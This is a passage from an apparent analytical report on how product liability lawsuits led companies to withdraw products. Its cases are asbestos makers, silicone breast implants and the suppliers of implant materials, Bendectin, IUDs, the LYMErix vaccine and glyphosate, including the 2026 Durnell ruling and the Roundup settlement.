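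Raymark Industries tried to keep its assets away from claimants, in effect making itself judgment-proof. In 1986 it created a subsidiary, Raytech, which ended up with Raymark's only two profitable divisions and none of its asbestos liability. A court held Raytech responsible for Raymark's claims in 1988, but Raytech filed for bankruptcy and contested the extent of its liability for another decade. The trust for claimants was still being finalized in 2002.

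### Claims against firms with slight links to asbestos

When a large defendant entered bankruptcy, its payments stopped, and plaintiffs' lawyers looked for other companies to make up the difference. By the end of 2002, plaintiffs had sued at least 8,400 organisations, in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. Companies outside the industries that made and installed asbestos products paid about a quarter of the costs in the early 1980s and about 60 percent by the late 1990s.

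The claimants also changed, as law firms arranged mass medical screenings near workplaces and filed claims for everyone whose X-rays showed signs of exposure. Textile factories, for example, had once lined their ventilation systems with asbestos, and the Cato Institute notes that many textile workers had scarred lungs but few were impaired by the scarring. A single worker might sue as many as 50 companies. Defendants often settled weak and strong claims together in groups because fighting each one would have cost more.

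People without cancer filed about 80 percent of claims in the 1980s and more than 90 percent by the late 1990s. The evidence available to RAND suggested that most of them could still carry out their daily activities normally when they filed. RAND estimated that claimants without cancer as a group received 47 to 61 percent of compensation between 1998 and 2002, depending on the method.

Many of these people had good reason to file early, because most states gave a worker only a year or two to sue after learning of an injury, and scarring counted as one. A worker who waited to see whether cancer developed could lose the right to sue. Some states later allowed a second suit for cancer, and some courts set up inactive dockets, which preserve a healthy worker's claim without processing it until the worker falls ill.

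### Where the money went

Claimants kept about $30 billion of the $70 billion that defendants and insurers spent through 2002. Defence costs took about $21 billion, and the claimants' own lawyers and expenses took about $19 billion. The defence share was higher in the 1980s, when companies contested the causes of disease and argued with one another and their insurers over who should pay. It fell once the companies had agreed standard terms with plaintiffs' lawyers.

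Insurers covered well over half of the spending through 2000, because companies had bought liability insurance long before anyone understood the scale of the claims. This further weakened the link between the payments and the people who had decided to sell asbestos.

Workers at the bankrupt companies also lost jobs, wages and savings, although most had no part in those decisions. Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *The Impact of Asbestos Liabilities on Workers in Bankrupt Firms*, estimated that the bankruptcies had cost 52,000 to 60,000 jobs. They compared employment at 31 bankrupt companies with that in the same industries over the five years before each filing. Displaced workers would lose an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 each over their lifetimes, mostly because their next jobs paid less. Those with company retirement accounts lost about a quarter of the accounts' value, since many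 held their employer's shares.

The American Insurance Association, whose members paid asbestos claims, commissioned the study. The study also attributes the whole difference between these companies and the rest of the industry to asbestos, although some of them may have been badly run or losing customers anyway. Ippolito (2005) argues that the workers' losses do not call for special policy, because people choose employers with different risks and those in riskier jobs receive higher pay. His argument is less convincing for someone who joined a company before anyone knew how large its asbestos liability would be.

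### Federal bans

In 1989 the EPA ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products over several years. The federal appeals court that had decided *Borel* overturned most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Bans on new uses and a few existing products survived. American consumption had already fallen 96 percent from its peak, and it fell another 63 percent over the next ten years without a general ban. The last American asbestos mine closed in 2002, which Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2025) attributes to falling use associated with health and liability problems.

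In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use, and imports of the raw fibre ended that May. Flanagan (2026) estimates in *Asbestos* that Americans used 50 tonnes in 2025, all from stockpiles. Chlorine manufacturers used all of it, in filters that keep the chemicals apart during production. Most of their plants must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036. One kind of gasket for disposing of nuclear materials remains legal until the end of 2037. Legal proceedings in 2025 could still change these dates.

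### Did lawsuits do the regulators' work?

Supporters of liability can point to the years after 1991, when companies kept abandoning asbestos even though the government had failed to ban it. The prospect of lawsuits gave them a continuing reason to do so. Lawsuits also revealed what makers had known in the 1930s and compensated people whom regulators had failed to protect, such as an insulator who had inhaled the fibres in 1945, too early for a tighter dust limit in 1975 to help.

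Critics answer that the payments came too late to protect that insulator and then fell on the wrong companies. The economist Joseph Stiglitz agreed that it made sense for manufacturers to bear some liability, but objected to suits against companies that could not have kept asbestos off the market (PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Suits Affect Worker Wages, 401(k) Values* (2002)). Such suits give a company little reason to behave better, because its conduct has little effect on what it pays.

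Supporters of asbestos liability are right about the main manufacturers, which had evidence of a serious danger and failed to warn the people exposed to it. Without liability, their shareholders would have kept the profits while sick workers bore the cost. Critics have the better argument about the later claims, which often moved money from companies with little responsibility to people who were not yet ill, with legal fees that exceeded what claimants received.

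The litigation may still have influenced companies that sell other slow-acting hazards, since they have seen what happened to Johns-Manville. But the warning weakened as claims spread to more companies, because a solvent company that had sold little asbestos could pay more towards a later claim than a large seller that had gone bankrupt.

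## Silicone breast implants and the suppliers of implant materials

Two separate withdrawals of medical products came amid lawsuits in the early 1990s, though people often treat them as one. In 1992 the FDA took silicone gel breast implants off general sale in the United States because their makers had not shown them to be safe. Around the same time, large chemical companies stopped selling plastics and silicone to makers of permanent implants of every kind, including heart valves and artificial joints. No regulator had asked them to stop, and they blamed the cost of lawsuits.

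### What Dow Corning knew about its implants

Two Texas surgeons developed the gel implant, a silicone rubber envelope filled with silicone gel, and a woman first received one in 1962. The largest maker was Dow Corning, a silicone company that Dow Chemical and Corning owned jointly. The FDA could not demand safety evidence for medical devices until 1976, and devices already on sale could stay on the market until the agency asked for data. The agency did not put breast implants in its strictest class until 1988, and it gave makers until July 1991 to submit safety evidence. By then nearly two million women in North America had received the implants, about 80 percent of them for cosmetic reasons, according to EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases*.

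A lawsuit had uncovered some relevant evidence years earlier. In 1984 a San Francisco jury accepted Maria Stern's claim that her implants had caused an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own tissues. It awarded her $1.7 million, mostly in punitive damages. *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*, by the television documentary series FRONTLINE, reports that her lawyer, Dan Bolton, had found internal documents in a Dow Corning storage area. A court order then sealed the evidence, and the FDA did not see it.

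Bolton later represented Mariann Hopkins, who received implants after breast surgery in 1976 and developed mixed connective tissue disease, an incurable illness that causes exhaustion, muscle pain and arthritis. The Ninth Circuit's *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp* (1994) describes what the jury heard. Dow Corning gave a task force less than five months to get a new gel implant to market and ignored design changes that would have reduced leakage. It told salesmen to wash their samples in the nearest restroom because the implants became oily when handled. The court says that the longest study of possible health effects lasted only 80 days, but it also describes a longer experiment on four dogs, in which inflammation around the implants after two years indicated an immune reaction. Dow Corning withheld the results for several years and then released them without the negative findings.

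In December 1991 the jury awarded Hopkins $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both awards. Company records were good evidence that Dow Corning had hidden a test result, but much weaker evidence that silicone had caused Hopkins's illness. Two of her own doctors had known of no such connection when she asked them.

### The FDA's decision and the makers who left

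In November 1991 a panel of FDA advisers found the makers' safety data inadequate, but recommended keeping the implants on sale for the time being, with limited access. After the Hopkins verdict, Bolton gave the agency documents it had never seen. In January 1992 the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, asked makers to suspend sales while his advisers considered the new information, and the makers agreed. In March Dow Corning, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Bioplasty left the business, while McGhan and Mentor stayed. In April Kessler allowed gel implants again, but only for breast reconstruction in women who joined a study.

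The number of lawsuits does not explain these departures. FRONTLINE counts only 137 suits against Dow Corning by the end of 1991, 3,558 a year later, and 19,092 by the end of 1994. Most women sued after the FDA's action had alarmed them. The restriction alone would also have ended most sales, since most buyers wanted implants for cosmetic reasons.

Liability still contributed to the withdrawal. Lawsuits uncovered evidence that Dow Corning had not given to the regulator, and the Hopkins award showed every maker how much a single case could cost. That risk probably mattered most to a company like Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug maker with a lot to lose and only a side business in implants. The two makers that stayed were smaller and more specialised, which fits Shavell's analysis of firms with few assets at risk.

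Women could still buy implants filled with salt water. Abrams (2004), in *The Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Controversy*, reports that members of the main American society of plastic surgeons performed 37,607 breast enlargements in 1992 and 225,818 in 2002. The scare probably made 1992 an unusually low year, but demand clearly continued after the restriction on gel. But salt-water implants felt less natural than gel and sometimes emptied after surgery, and about 97 percent of implant patients had chosen gel before the restriction.

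### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In March 1994 Dow Corning, Baxter, Bristol-Myers Squibb and 3M agreed to a $4.25 billion class action settlement, then the largest in history. It set payments for particular illnesses, and women did not need to prove that their implants had caused their illness. By June 1995 about 440,000 women had registered, so the fund would have paid them an average of less than $10,000 each. Dow Corning, the largest contributor, had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in May, and the other companies replaced the agreement with a less generous one.

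Dow Corning won eight of the 15 suits that had reached trial by the end of 1995, lost six and got a split decision in one. But about 20,000 suits were pending when it filed for bankruptcy. If each had cost $100,000 to defend, defending them all would have cost $2 billion, even if the company had won every one.

Multinational Monitor (1995), a magazine critical of big companies, suspected another motive for the bankruptcy, which was to halt the suits while Congress considered a bill that would have ended the liability of companies that only supplied gel. Dow Corning had supplied 81 percent of the gel in all breast implants. The bankruptcy took no implants off the market, because Dow Corning had stopped making them three years earlier.

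Dow Corning's 1998 reorganisation plan offered $3.2 billion, and California Healthline's *Dow Corning* reports that 176,000 women were eligible for payments. A woman could take $2,000 and give up any disease claim, or seek between $10,000 and $250,000 for an illness. *Dow Corning settlement*, in the medical device trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, reports that the last objectors dropped their suit in 2004, nine years after the bankruptcy filing.

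### What researchers found about disease

The first large study of connective tissue disease in women with implants appeared in 1994, after the lawsuits had begun, and found no increase in risk. Judges then took the unusual step of finding their own experts. Sam Pointer, the judge handling the federal cases before trial, appointed four independent scientists to review the evidence. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) reports that the process involved about 27,000 cases and took three years. The panel cost about $1 million, and lawyers to represent its members cost more than another $1 million. Both sides questioned the scientists on video so that juries around the country could watch the testimony.

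In December 1998 the panel reported that the combined results of 20 studies showed no meaningful link between implants and connective tissue disease. The smallest increase in risk the data could detect was between 20 and 80 percent, depending on the disease, so the panel could have missed a smaller effect. But an effect that small would rarely justify a verdict for a plaintiff. If implants raised the risk of a disease by 80 percent, then of every 18 women with implants who had it, 10 would have developed it anyway. Without other evidence, a court could not conclude that the implant had probably caused any one woman's illness.

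In *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), the Institute of Medicine also found no convincing evidence that implants caused connective tissue disease, cancer or neurological illness, and neither did a British government review. *Institute of Medicine Report on Breast Implants*, from a website critical of implants, objects that the American report covered only 17 studies of the health of women with implants. Others argue that researchers looked for recognised diseases and could have missed an unusual new one. Pointer's panel had considered that possibility and found too little evidence for it. No study can exclude a very rare effect, but implants probably did not cause the illnesses behind most of the lawsuits.

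The Institute was more worried about damage in and around the breast. Implants rupture, scar tissue can tighten painfully around them, and many women need further operations. According to National Academies Press's summary, the Institute advised that implants do not last forever and that many women should expect to need more than one. Some women told the Institute's committee that their doctors had promised the implants would last a lifetime, so a claim for failure to warn about rupture had a sounder basis than one about autoimmune disease.

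In 2006 the FDA allowed gel implants back into general use, for reconstruction at any age and for cosmetic enlargement from the age of 22. The agency had good reason to restrict an untested product in 1992. The delay after 1999 is harder to justify, because the link to the feared diseases had not been confirmed and women in Britain had been able to buy gel implants throughout.

In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma, in the scar tissue around the implant. By June 2024 it had recorded 1,380 cases and 64 deaths. About three-quarters of the cases involved implants with a textured surface and 3 percent involved smooth ones. About a quarter involved implants filled with salt water instead of silicone gel. The surface therefore seems to matter more than the gel, which was the subject of the 1990s lawsuits.

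The number of lymphoma cases linked to breast implants is uncertain because the FDA relies on others to report them, as its *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* explains. Citeline's *Cases Of Rare Lymphoma Linked To Breast Implants Increase* reports that the FDA in 2018 cited estimates of lifetime risk ranging from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000 women with textured implants. Allergan withdrew its main textured line worldwide in 2019. Since 2021 the FDA has limited sales of implants to doctors and clinics that agree to explain the risks to patients.

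### Vitek and five cents' worth of Teflon

The chemical companies' withdrawal began with a much smaller product. Vitek, a Houston company, made implants for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. The implants contained Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. *Knee orthopedics as a template for the temporomandibular joint*, a medical review, notes that the FDA cleared one of them in 1983 although Teflon had fragmented in similar hip replacements. Surgeons liked the product at first, but then the implants began to break up in patients' jaws, the bone around them wasted away, and in some cases the damage broke through into the skull.

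Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. The FDA recalled one of its jaw implants, and Vitek had made as many as 30,000 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Recall of Jaw Implants* (1991). The agency had to warn patients itself because the company could not. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Vitek's bankruptcy had produced a settlement fund of $22 million for 2,300 claimants, or about $9,600 each. The claimants had a strong case against a company that could not pay, so many sued DuPont.

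Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont then faced 651 suits from 1,605 patients and their spouses in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon, and the company's total revenue from the product was a few thousand dollars. DuPont eventually won every suit that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or more than $1,300 for each of the 30,000 implants.

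Under a policy dating from the 1950s, DuPont sold materials to device makers while stating that it had not made them for medical use and that buyers must rely on their own medical judgement. It often referred buyers to published research on bad reactions to implants. The law did not normally hold the supplier of a sound, general-purpose material responsible for what a customer built from it, but DuPont still had to establish this defence in hundreds of separate suits.

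### The suppliers withdraw

In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants within about a year. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont Discontinuing Sale of Raw Materials to Makers of Permanent Implants* quotes DuPont's complaint about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. The company would still supply makers of devices that stayed in the body for less than 30 days, but only under contracts that addressed the legal risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992.

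In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. The association had an interest in this result because it wanted Congress to protect suppliers, but the suppliers' behaviour supports it. Many that kept selling required customers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

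Suppliers gave up very little revenue by leaving the implant market. For every $20,000 that polymer makers earned from other industries, implants brought in about $1. According to White House papers in the Clinton Library's *Product Liability* file, worldwide sales of a resin used in artificial heart valves came to $214.50 for all medical uses in 1992.

A heart valve is worth far more than the resin in it, so a supplier could in theory have charged enough to cover its risk. Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show when this fails. Suppose the material costs nothing to produce, and device makers value the amount in one implant at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The supplier earns the most by charging $50 and selling to half of them. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of $40, its best price is $70 and it sells to only 30 percent. Once the legal cost reaches $100, no price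 is profitable, so the supplier leaves the implant market and keeps its profits from carpets, cars and other products.

The obstacles were greater in practice than in the model. After Vitek, nobody could estimate the legal cost with confidence, and negotiating a special contract with every small device maker would have cost more than the sales were worth. Charging implant makers a higher price was also hard, because they could buy the same plastic from wholesalers. A small company's promise to cover DuPont's losses offered little protection if the company could go bankrupt, as Vitek had.

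The shortage also threatened devices other than jaw and breast implants. Witnesses told a Senate hearing in 1994 that many materials had no other supplier, and that finding and testing a replacement was very expensive. Device makers stockpiled what they could and moved money from new products to securing materials for existing ones. These accounts describe devices nearly leaving the market, but not patients going without pacemakers. New products suffered more, and Galasso and Luo found that patents for other implants fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices. They suggest that suppliers to small AI and robotics companies could respond to liability in the same way.

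### Had suppliers ever lost?

A draft statement for President Clinton in August 1998 said that suppliers of implant materials had never been found liable. The attached background note said "rarely if ever", and Congress wrote "very rarely". The more cautious versions were more accurate. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont* reports that an Oregon jury awarded $468,000 to Judy Hoyt, a Vitek patient, because DuPont had failed to warn consumers. DuPont said it would appeal, and the award presumably did not stand, since Galasso and Luo report that the company won all its trials in the end.

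Dow Chemical lost a case, though not simply as a supplier. In 1995 a Nevada jury ordered it to pay $14.1 million to Charlotte Mahlum, a Dow Corning customer, and her husband, according to the BMJ's *US woman wins compensation in breast implant case*. Dow Chemical had tested silicone for Dow Corning, and the jury found that it had helped to conceal the dangers. In December 1998 Nevada's highest court upheld the compensation but overturned the $10 million in punitive damages. California's courts dismissed 1,800 suits against Dow Chemical. The Gray Sheet's *Breast implant litigation* explains that the state's top court considered that the company could not have foreseen the injuries on the basis of its research. Suppliers, like vaccine makers, therefore faced courts that disagreed from state to state.

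### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which President Clinton signed that August. It protects companies that supply raw materials or component parts for implants from liability. The act defines implants as devices intended to stay in the body for at least 30 days, some shorter-term devices inserted through a surgical opening, and surgical stitches. A supplier can still be liable if it also made or sold the finished implant, or if its material caused the injury by failing to meet the agreed specifications.

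The main benefit for suppliers is a quick way out of a lawsuit. An injured person must normally sue the implant's maker as well as the supplier. The supplier can then ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, and the other side usually cannot demand its documents or question its staff until the judge has ruled. If the only dispute is whether the material met its specifications, the judge may allow questions on that point alone. The judge decides from written statements and must release the supplier unless one of the exceptions may apply. This addressed DuPont's problem, since its largest expense had been legal defense rather than damages.

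A court can bring the supplier back after the trial if the injured person or the maker asks within 90 days of a final judgment. The judge must find that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury, and either that the maker should pay less as a result or that the injured person is unlikely to collect in full from the others. President Clinton had vetoed the 1996 liability bill partly because it protected suppliers that knew, or should have known, that their material was unsuitable. The new procedure met most of his objection. But because it begins with a judgment against the maker, it may be slow or unavailable when the maker is already bankrupt.

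Walter and Richards (1999), in *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, show how the Act could leave an injured patient with only part of the damages. Suppose a jury sets the damages for a defective design at $1 million and assigns 75 percent of the blame to a component supplier, which was not negligent, and 25 percent to the implant's maker. Because the Act protects the supplier, the patient receives $250,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Walter and Richards accept this protection for sellers of bulk plastic, who earn pennies and have no control over the implant. They object to protecting makers of specialised components, who earn much more and know exactly what their parts are for. They attribute this wider coverage to industry lobbying.

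Congress excluded claims over the silicone gel or envelope in gel-filled breast implants from the Act. Lawyers may not tell a jury about the exclusion, and under the Act it implies nothing about whether silicone is harmful. Congress made the exclusion for political reasons. Thousands of suits over breast implants were pending, and Walter and Richards report that leaving them alone won the support of plaintiffs' lawyers. Litigation over this silicone had helped cause the shortage, but the Act gave its suppliers no protection, even though the scientific case against the material was collapsing.

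The White House also resisted Baxter's request to extend the same protection to suppliers of plastic for intravenous bags and catheters. Baxter made the request because its supplier's new owner was worried about liability. Officials asked whether anyone had ever sued over those materials and learned that nobody had. The final Act did not cover the bags.

A year after the Act, device makers had seen only a modest improvement in supply, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*. Implant patenting began to catch up after four or five years, which fits a gradual return of suppliers but could have had other causes. The slow recovery is not surprising, since suppliers could not know how courts would apply the new procedure and had almost no revenue to gain from selling to implant makers. DuPont now sells materials and finished components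 for medical devices, though it still reviews its customers under a special policy for medical uses.

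## Other withdrawals: a pregnancy drug, contraceptives, a Lyme vaccine and a weedkiller

Ten years before DuPont stopped supplying implant makers, a drug company made a similar choice and stopped selling Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. Doctors had no other approved drug to prescribe for the condition.

### Bendectin

Bendectin combined the antihistamine doxylamine with pyridoxine, a form of vitamin B6. Nausea and vomiting affect up to 80 percent of pregnant women, and Bendectin was the only treatment the FDA had approved, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. Tens of millions of women took it from the 1950s onwards.

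About 3 percent of all babies have a major birth defect, so with this many users, some were certain to have babies with defects that Bendectin did not cause. Parents had reason to be suspicious. Thalidomide, another drug for morning sickness, had caused thousands of severe limb defects around 1960, and Bendectin's maker had tried to bring thalidomide to the United States. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had helped expose thalidomide, later published a paper that blamed Bendectin too. A tribunal found that he had falsified data.

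Families filed about 2,000 suits in all. Merrell Dow, the manufacturer, stopped making the drug in June 1983 and blamed the cost of legal defence and insurance. It won its most important victories after that, including in 1985, when an Ohio jury rejected more than 1,100 claims in a single trial. Other juries awarded millions of dollars, but judges overturned nearly all of those verdicts.

The best-known case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished recalculations of the existing studies. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are scientifically reliable before a jury hears the testimony, and a lower court then ruled for the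 company. Merrell Dow had withdrawn the drug in 1983, ten years before it could rely on that rule.

The FDA concluded in 1983, and again in 1999, that the drug was not withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The second finding cleared the way for other companies to sell copies, but the same combination of ingredients did not return to the US market until April 2013, under the name Diclegis. It was available in Canada throughout.

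The contrast with Canada is the best evidence of how losing the drug affected patients. *Maternal safety* reports that American hospital admissions for the most severe form of morning sickness doubled after the withdrawal. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold rise between 1983 and 1988, with no such trend in Canada. If 5 in every 1,000 pregnant women had needed hospital treatment before the withdrawal, a doubling would mean about 18,000 more admissions a year, based on 3.6 million annual births.

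The withdrawal may not have caused the whole increase, since American hospitals could have changed their admission practices for other reasons. Women could replace the drug by buying doxylamine, which pharmacies sold as a sleeping pill, and vitamin B6 separately. But callers to a Canadian helpline reported that American doctors often tried to avoid all medication in pregnancy, so many patients probably never learned of this substitute.

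There are also doubts about how well the drug works. The FDA's 2013 approval relied on one trial, and *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* points out that publications about that trial described its methods and outcomes differently. If the benefit is small, the drug's withdrawal is less likely to explain why admissions doubled. The safety evidence is not unanimous either. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* describes a large Quebec study that linked use in the first three months to a higher risk of major birth defects. This is one result against dozens, but it means that calling the drug harmless is a judgement about the weight of evidence.

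### The Dalkon Shield and the Copper-7

In 1971, A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device (IUD), which is a small object that a doctor places in the womb to prevent pregnancy. At its peak, about 2.2 million American women used it. Its tail string was a bundle of fine filaments instead of the single strand used in other IUDs, and bacteria could travel up between the filaments into the womb. Some women became infertile, and some died of infected miscarriages.

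Robins stopped American sales in 1974 at the FDA's request, but most of the legal cost came later. More than 327,000 people made claims. The company filed for Chapter 11 in 1985, and its reorganisation created a trust of about $2.5 billion, less than $8,000 per claim.

The Copper-7, an IUD that the drug company G.D. Searle introduced in the 1970s, differed from the Dalkon Shield. It had a single-strand string and a thin copper wire that made it more effective. Research in the early 1980s found that women with a Dalkon Shield had about five times the risk of pelvic infection of women with other IUDs. Searle nevertheless stopped selling the Copper-7 in the United States at the start of 1986. It had won most of its trials but reported spending about $1.5 million to defend four suits. At that rate, defending the 300 or so suits still pending would have cost more than $110 million.

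The Dalkon Shield made the Copper-7 harder to sell. Lawyers who had prepared Shield cases had experts and documents ready for suits over other IUDs. Early medical studies often put all IUDs in one group, which made the safer ones look worse. Insurers were cutting back liability cover in 1985 and 1986 and had little reason to study the differences between devices with tiny sales. Searle also had more to lose after the chemical company Monsanto bought it in 1985, because a large parent is a more attractive target for lawsuits.

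In 1988 a Minnesota jury awarded about $8.7 million, mostly in punitive damages, to a woman who blamed Searle's Copper-7 IUD for her infertility, after hearing evidence that the company had played down the risk. The case gives reason to doubt Searle's warnings, but much less reason to take copper IUDs off the market, since doctors now regard them as among the safest and most effective contraceptives.

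Another maker had left the market in 1985, so after Searle's exit American women could buy only one IUD, a hormonal device that a doctor had to replace every year. The share of American contraceptive users who relied on an IUD fell from about 7 percent in 1982 to about 2 percent in 1988. Copper IUDs returned in 1988, when a small new company launched one that the FDA had approved in 1984. The company had no old units in use and asked each patient to sign a detailed consent form. Its launch suggests that liability for new devices was affordable, although a small company had less to lose in court.

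### LYMErix

Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, can damage the joints and nerves. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its vaccine LYMErix on 10,936 people at 31 American sites. *Lessons Unlearned* reports 66 confirmed cases in the placebo group and 16 in the vaccinated group, a reduction of 76 percent. Serious side effects were no more common in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. The FDA licensed the vaccine in December 1998.

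LYMErix would have been hard to sell even without lawsuits. It required three doses, and *What Stage Are We at in the Development of Vaccines* reports that two doses gave only 49 percent protection. People would also have needed repeated boosters, because the vaccine worked only while antibody levels in the blood stayed high. Lyme disease is common in only some parts of the country, and the government's vaccine advisers merely suggested that doctors consider LYMErix for adults and older teenagers with heavy exposure to ticks. A recommendation for all children would have brought steady sales and the protection of the federal compensation fund.

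The safety scare over LYMErix began before the vaccine was licensed, when the trial's lead investigator presented new data at an FDA advisory meeting in May 1998. The data suggested that Lyme bacteria might set off autoimmune arthritis in people with certain genes. One of the bacterium's surface proteins partly resembles a human protein, so the immune system might attack both. *The year that shaped the outcome of the OspA vaccine* explains that nobody had briefed the panel beforehand, so its members could not gather evidence on the question. The concern was mainly about natural infection, but the vaccine contained the same bacterial protein.

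From late 1999, more than 100 people sued, claiming that the vaccine had given them arthritis. The FDA's advisers looked again in 2001, found no good evidence that vaccinated people developed arthritis more often than others, and left LYMErix on sale. GSK withdrew it in February 2002, citing poor sales. Companies had distributed about 1.5 million doses in the early years, enough for at most 500,000 full courses, but GSK expected to sell only about 10,000 doses in 2002, which would have brought in about $500,000 at roughly $50 each. GSK settled the main lawsuit in 2003, paying about $1 million to the lawyers and nothing to the people who had received the vaccine.

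Few companies would keep a vaccine on the market for $500,000 a year, so weak demand was reason enough for GSK to withdraw LYMErix. *Expanding the role of bacterial vaccines into life-course vaccination strategies* reaches the same conclusion and attributes the low demand to the weak recommendation, lack of interest among doctors and patients, and bad publicity over unconfirmed safety concerns. *Vaccination against Lyme disease* gives more weight to the public's reaction. Lawsuits are relevant to both explanations because they kept the arthritis theory in the news. They probably hurt LYMErix more by frightening customers than by costing GSK money.

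The withdrawal also seems to have discouraged companies from developing another Lyme vaccine, mainly because they doubt people would accept it. *The Lyme Disease Vaccine Paradox* reports that LYMErix is still the only one regulators have approved for humans, and estimates that more than 476,000 Americans catch the disease each year. A newer candidate, VLA15, targets the same protein as LYMErix.

### Glyphosate

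Monsanto introduced the weedkiller Roundup in 1974, with glyphosate as its active ingredient. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer when people use it as directed. Their conclusions differ partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA estimates the risk at realistic doses.

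The plaintiffs blame glyphosate for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A 2018 study of about 54,000 American pesticide users found no link. A 2019 analysis that combined several studies found a 41 percent higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. Even if that figure is right, 100 of every 141 heavily exposed people with the disease would have developed it anyway.

About 200,000 people have made claims over Roundup against Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. Only 25 trials had taken place before October 2026, and juries reached very different verdicts. A Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion, but Bayer counted 17 of the trials as favourable outcomes, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026). The litigation had cost the company more than $11 billion by then.

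#### Leaving the garden and staying on the farm

In July 2021 Bayer announced that it would replace glyphosate in its American home and garden products from 2023. Bayer (2021) said this was "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". Few companies have explained a withdrawal so plainly, and the numbers support the explanation. AgWeb's *Bayer to pull Glyphosate from U.S. Lawn and Garden Markets* reports that home users had brought more than 90 percent of the claims. In a settlement with the New York Attorney General, the company estimated that consumer sales of glyphosate products in the state came to $117.8 million from 2015 to 2021, or about $17 million a year.

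Gardeners can still buy Roundup, but it now contains other weedkillers. Whether the change helps or harms them depends on how safe the replacements are, which the lawsuits did not test.

Bayer kept selling glyphosate to farmers, who would find it much harder to replace. Many grow crops genetically engineered to resist it, so they can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. By leaving, Bayer would give up a $2.4 billion U.S. glyphosate business (Fertilizer Daily, *Bayer consolidates $2.4 billion U.S. glyphosate business into new Ruveon unit*, 2026). The company still warned that it might have to stop selling to farmers if the lawsuits continued.

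#### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell sprayed Roundup in the parks of his St. Louis neighbourhood for more than 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him about cancer. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the award by seven votes to two.

The decision depended on the federal pesticide law, which forbids states from requiring labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a jury verdict for failure to warn would in effect require a different label, so federal law pre-empts the claim. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that Monsanto could have added a warning without breaking federal law (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Bayer a shield against 200,000 Roundup cancer suits*).

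The ruling blocks the most common kind of Roundup claim but leaves room for others, such as design defect. In October 2026, the first jury to hear those other claims after the ruling sided with Bayer against three women who argued that Roundup was too dangerous to sell at all.

In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion for people who used Roundup before February 2026, including those who fall ill later. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports average payments of $10,000 to $165,000, depending on exposure, age and the severity of the illness. The judge saw a risk that Bayer would file for bankruptcy without the deal. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer, objected that it denied future patients any chance of punitive damages while the product stayed on the market.

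The settlement costs Bayer an average of at most about $345 million a year over 21 years. Bayer would owe this money even if it stopped selling glyphosate, so the settlement is no reason to leave the farm market. The *Durnell* ruling should also reduce the liability on future sales. If lawsuits were the main threat to the farm business, Bayer should now be willing to stay in it.

Bayer's statements since the ruling have been mixed. On 1 July, less than a week later, it asked the government for import duties on Chinese glyphosate and called its American business "not sustainable" as it stood. The next day it moved that business into a separate unit, Ruveon, and described this as a sign of its "ongoing commitment" to the glyphosate market. Two weeks later it dropped the request for duties after corn growers complained about the cost (Yarrow, 2026, *Bayer withdraws request for glyphosate duties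 after farmer backlash*). Some investors hope the new unit will lead to a spin-off or sale, according to Ergenay's *Bayer fuels break-up talk as Roundup placed in separate business*.

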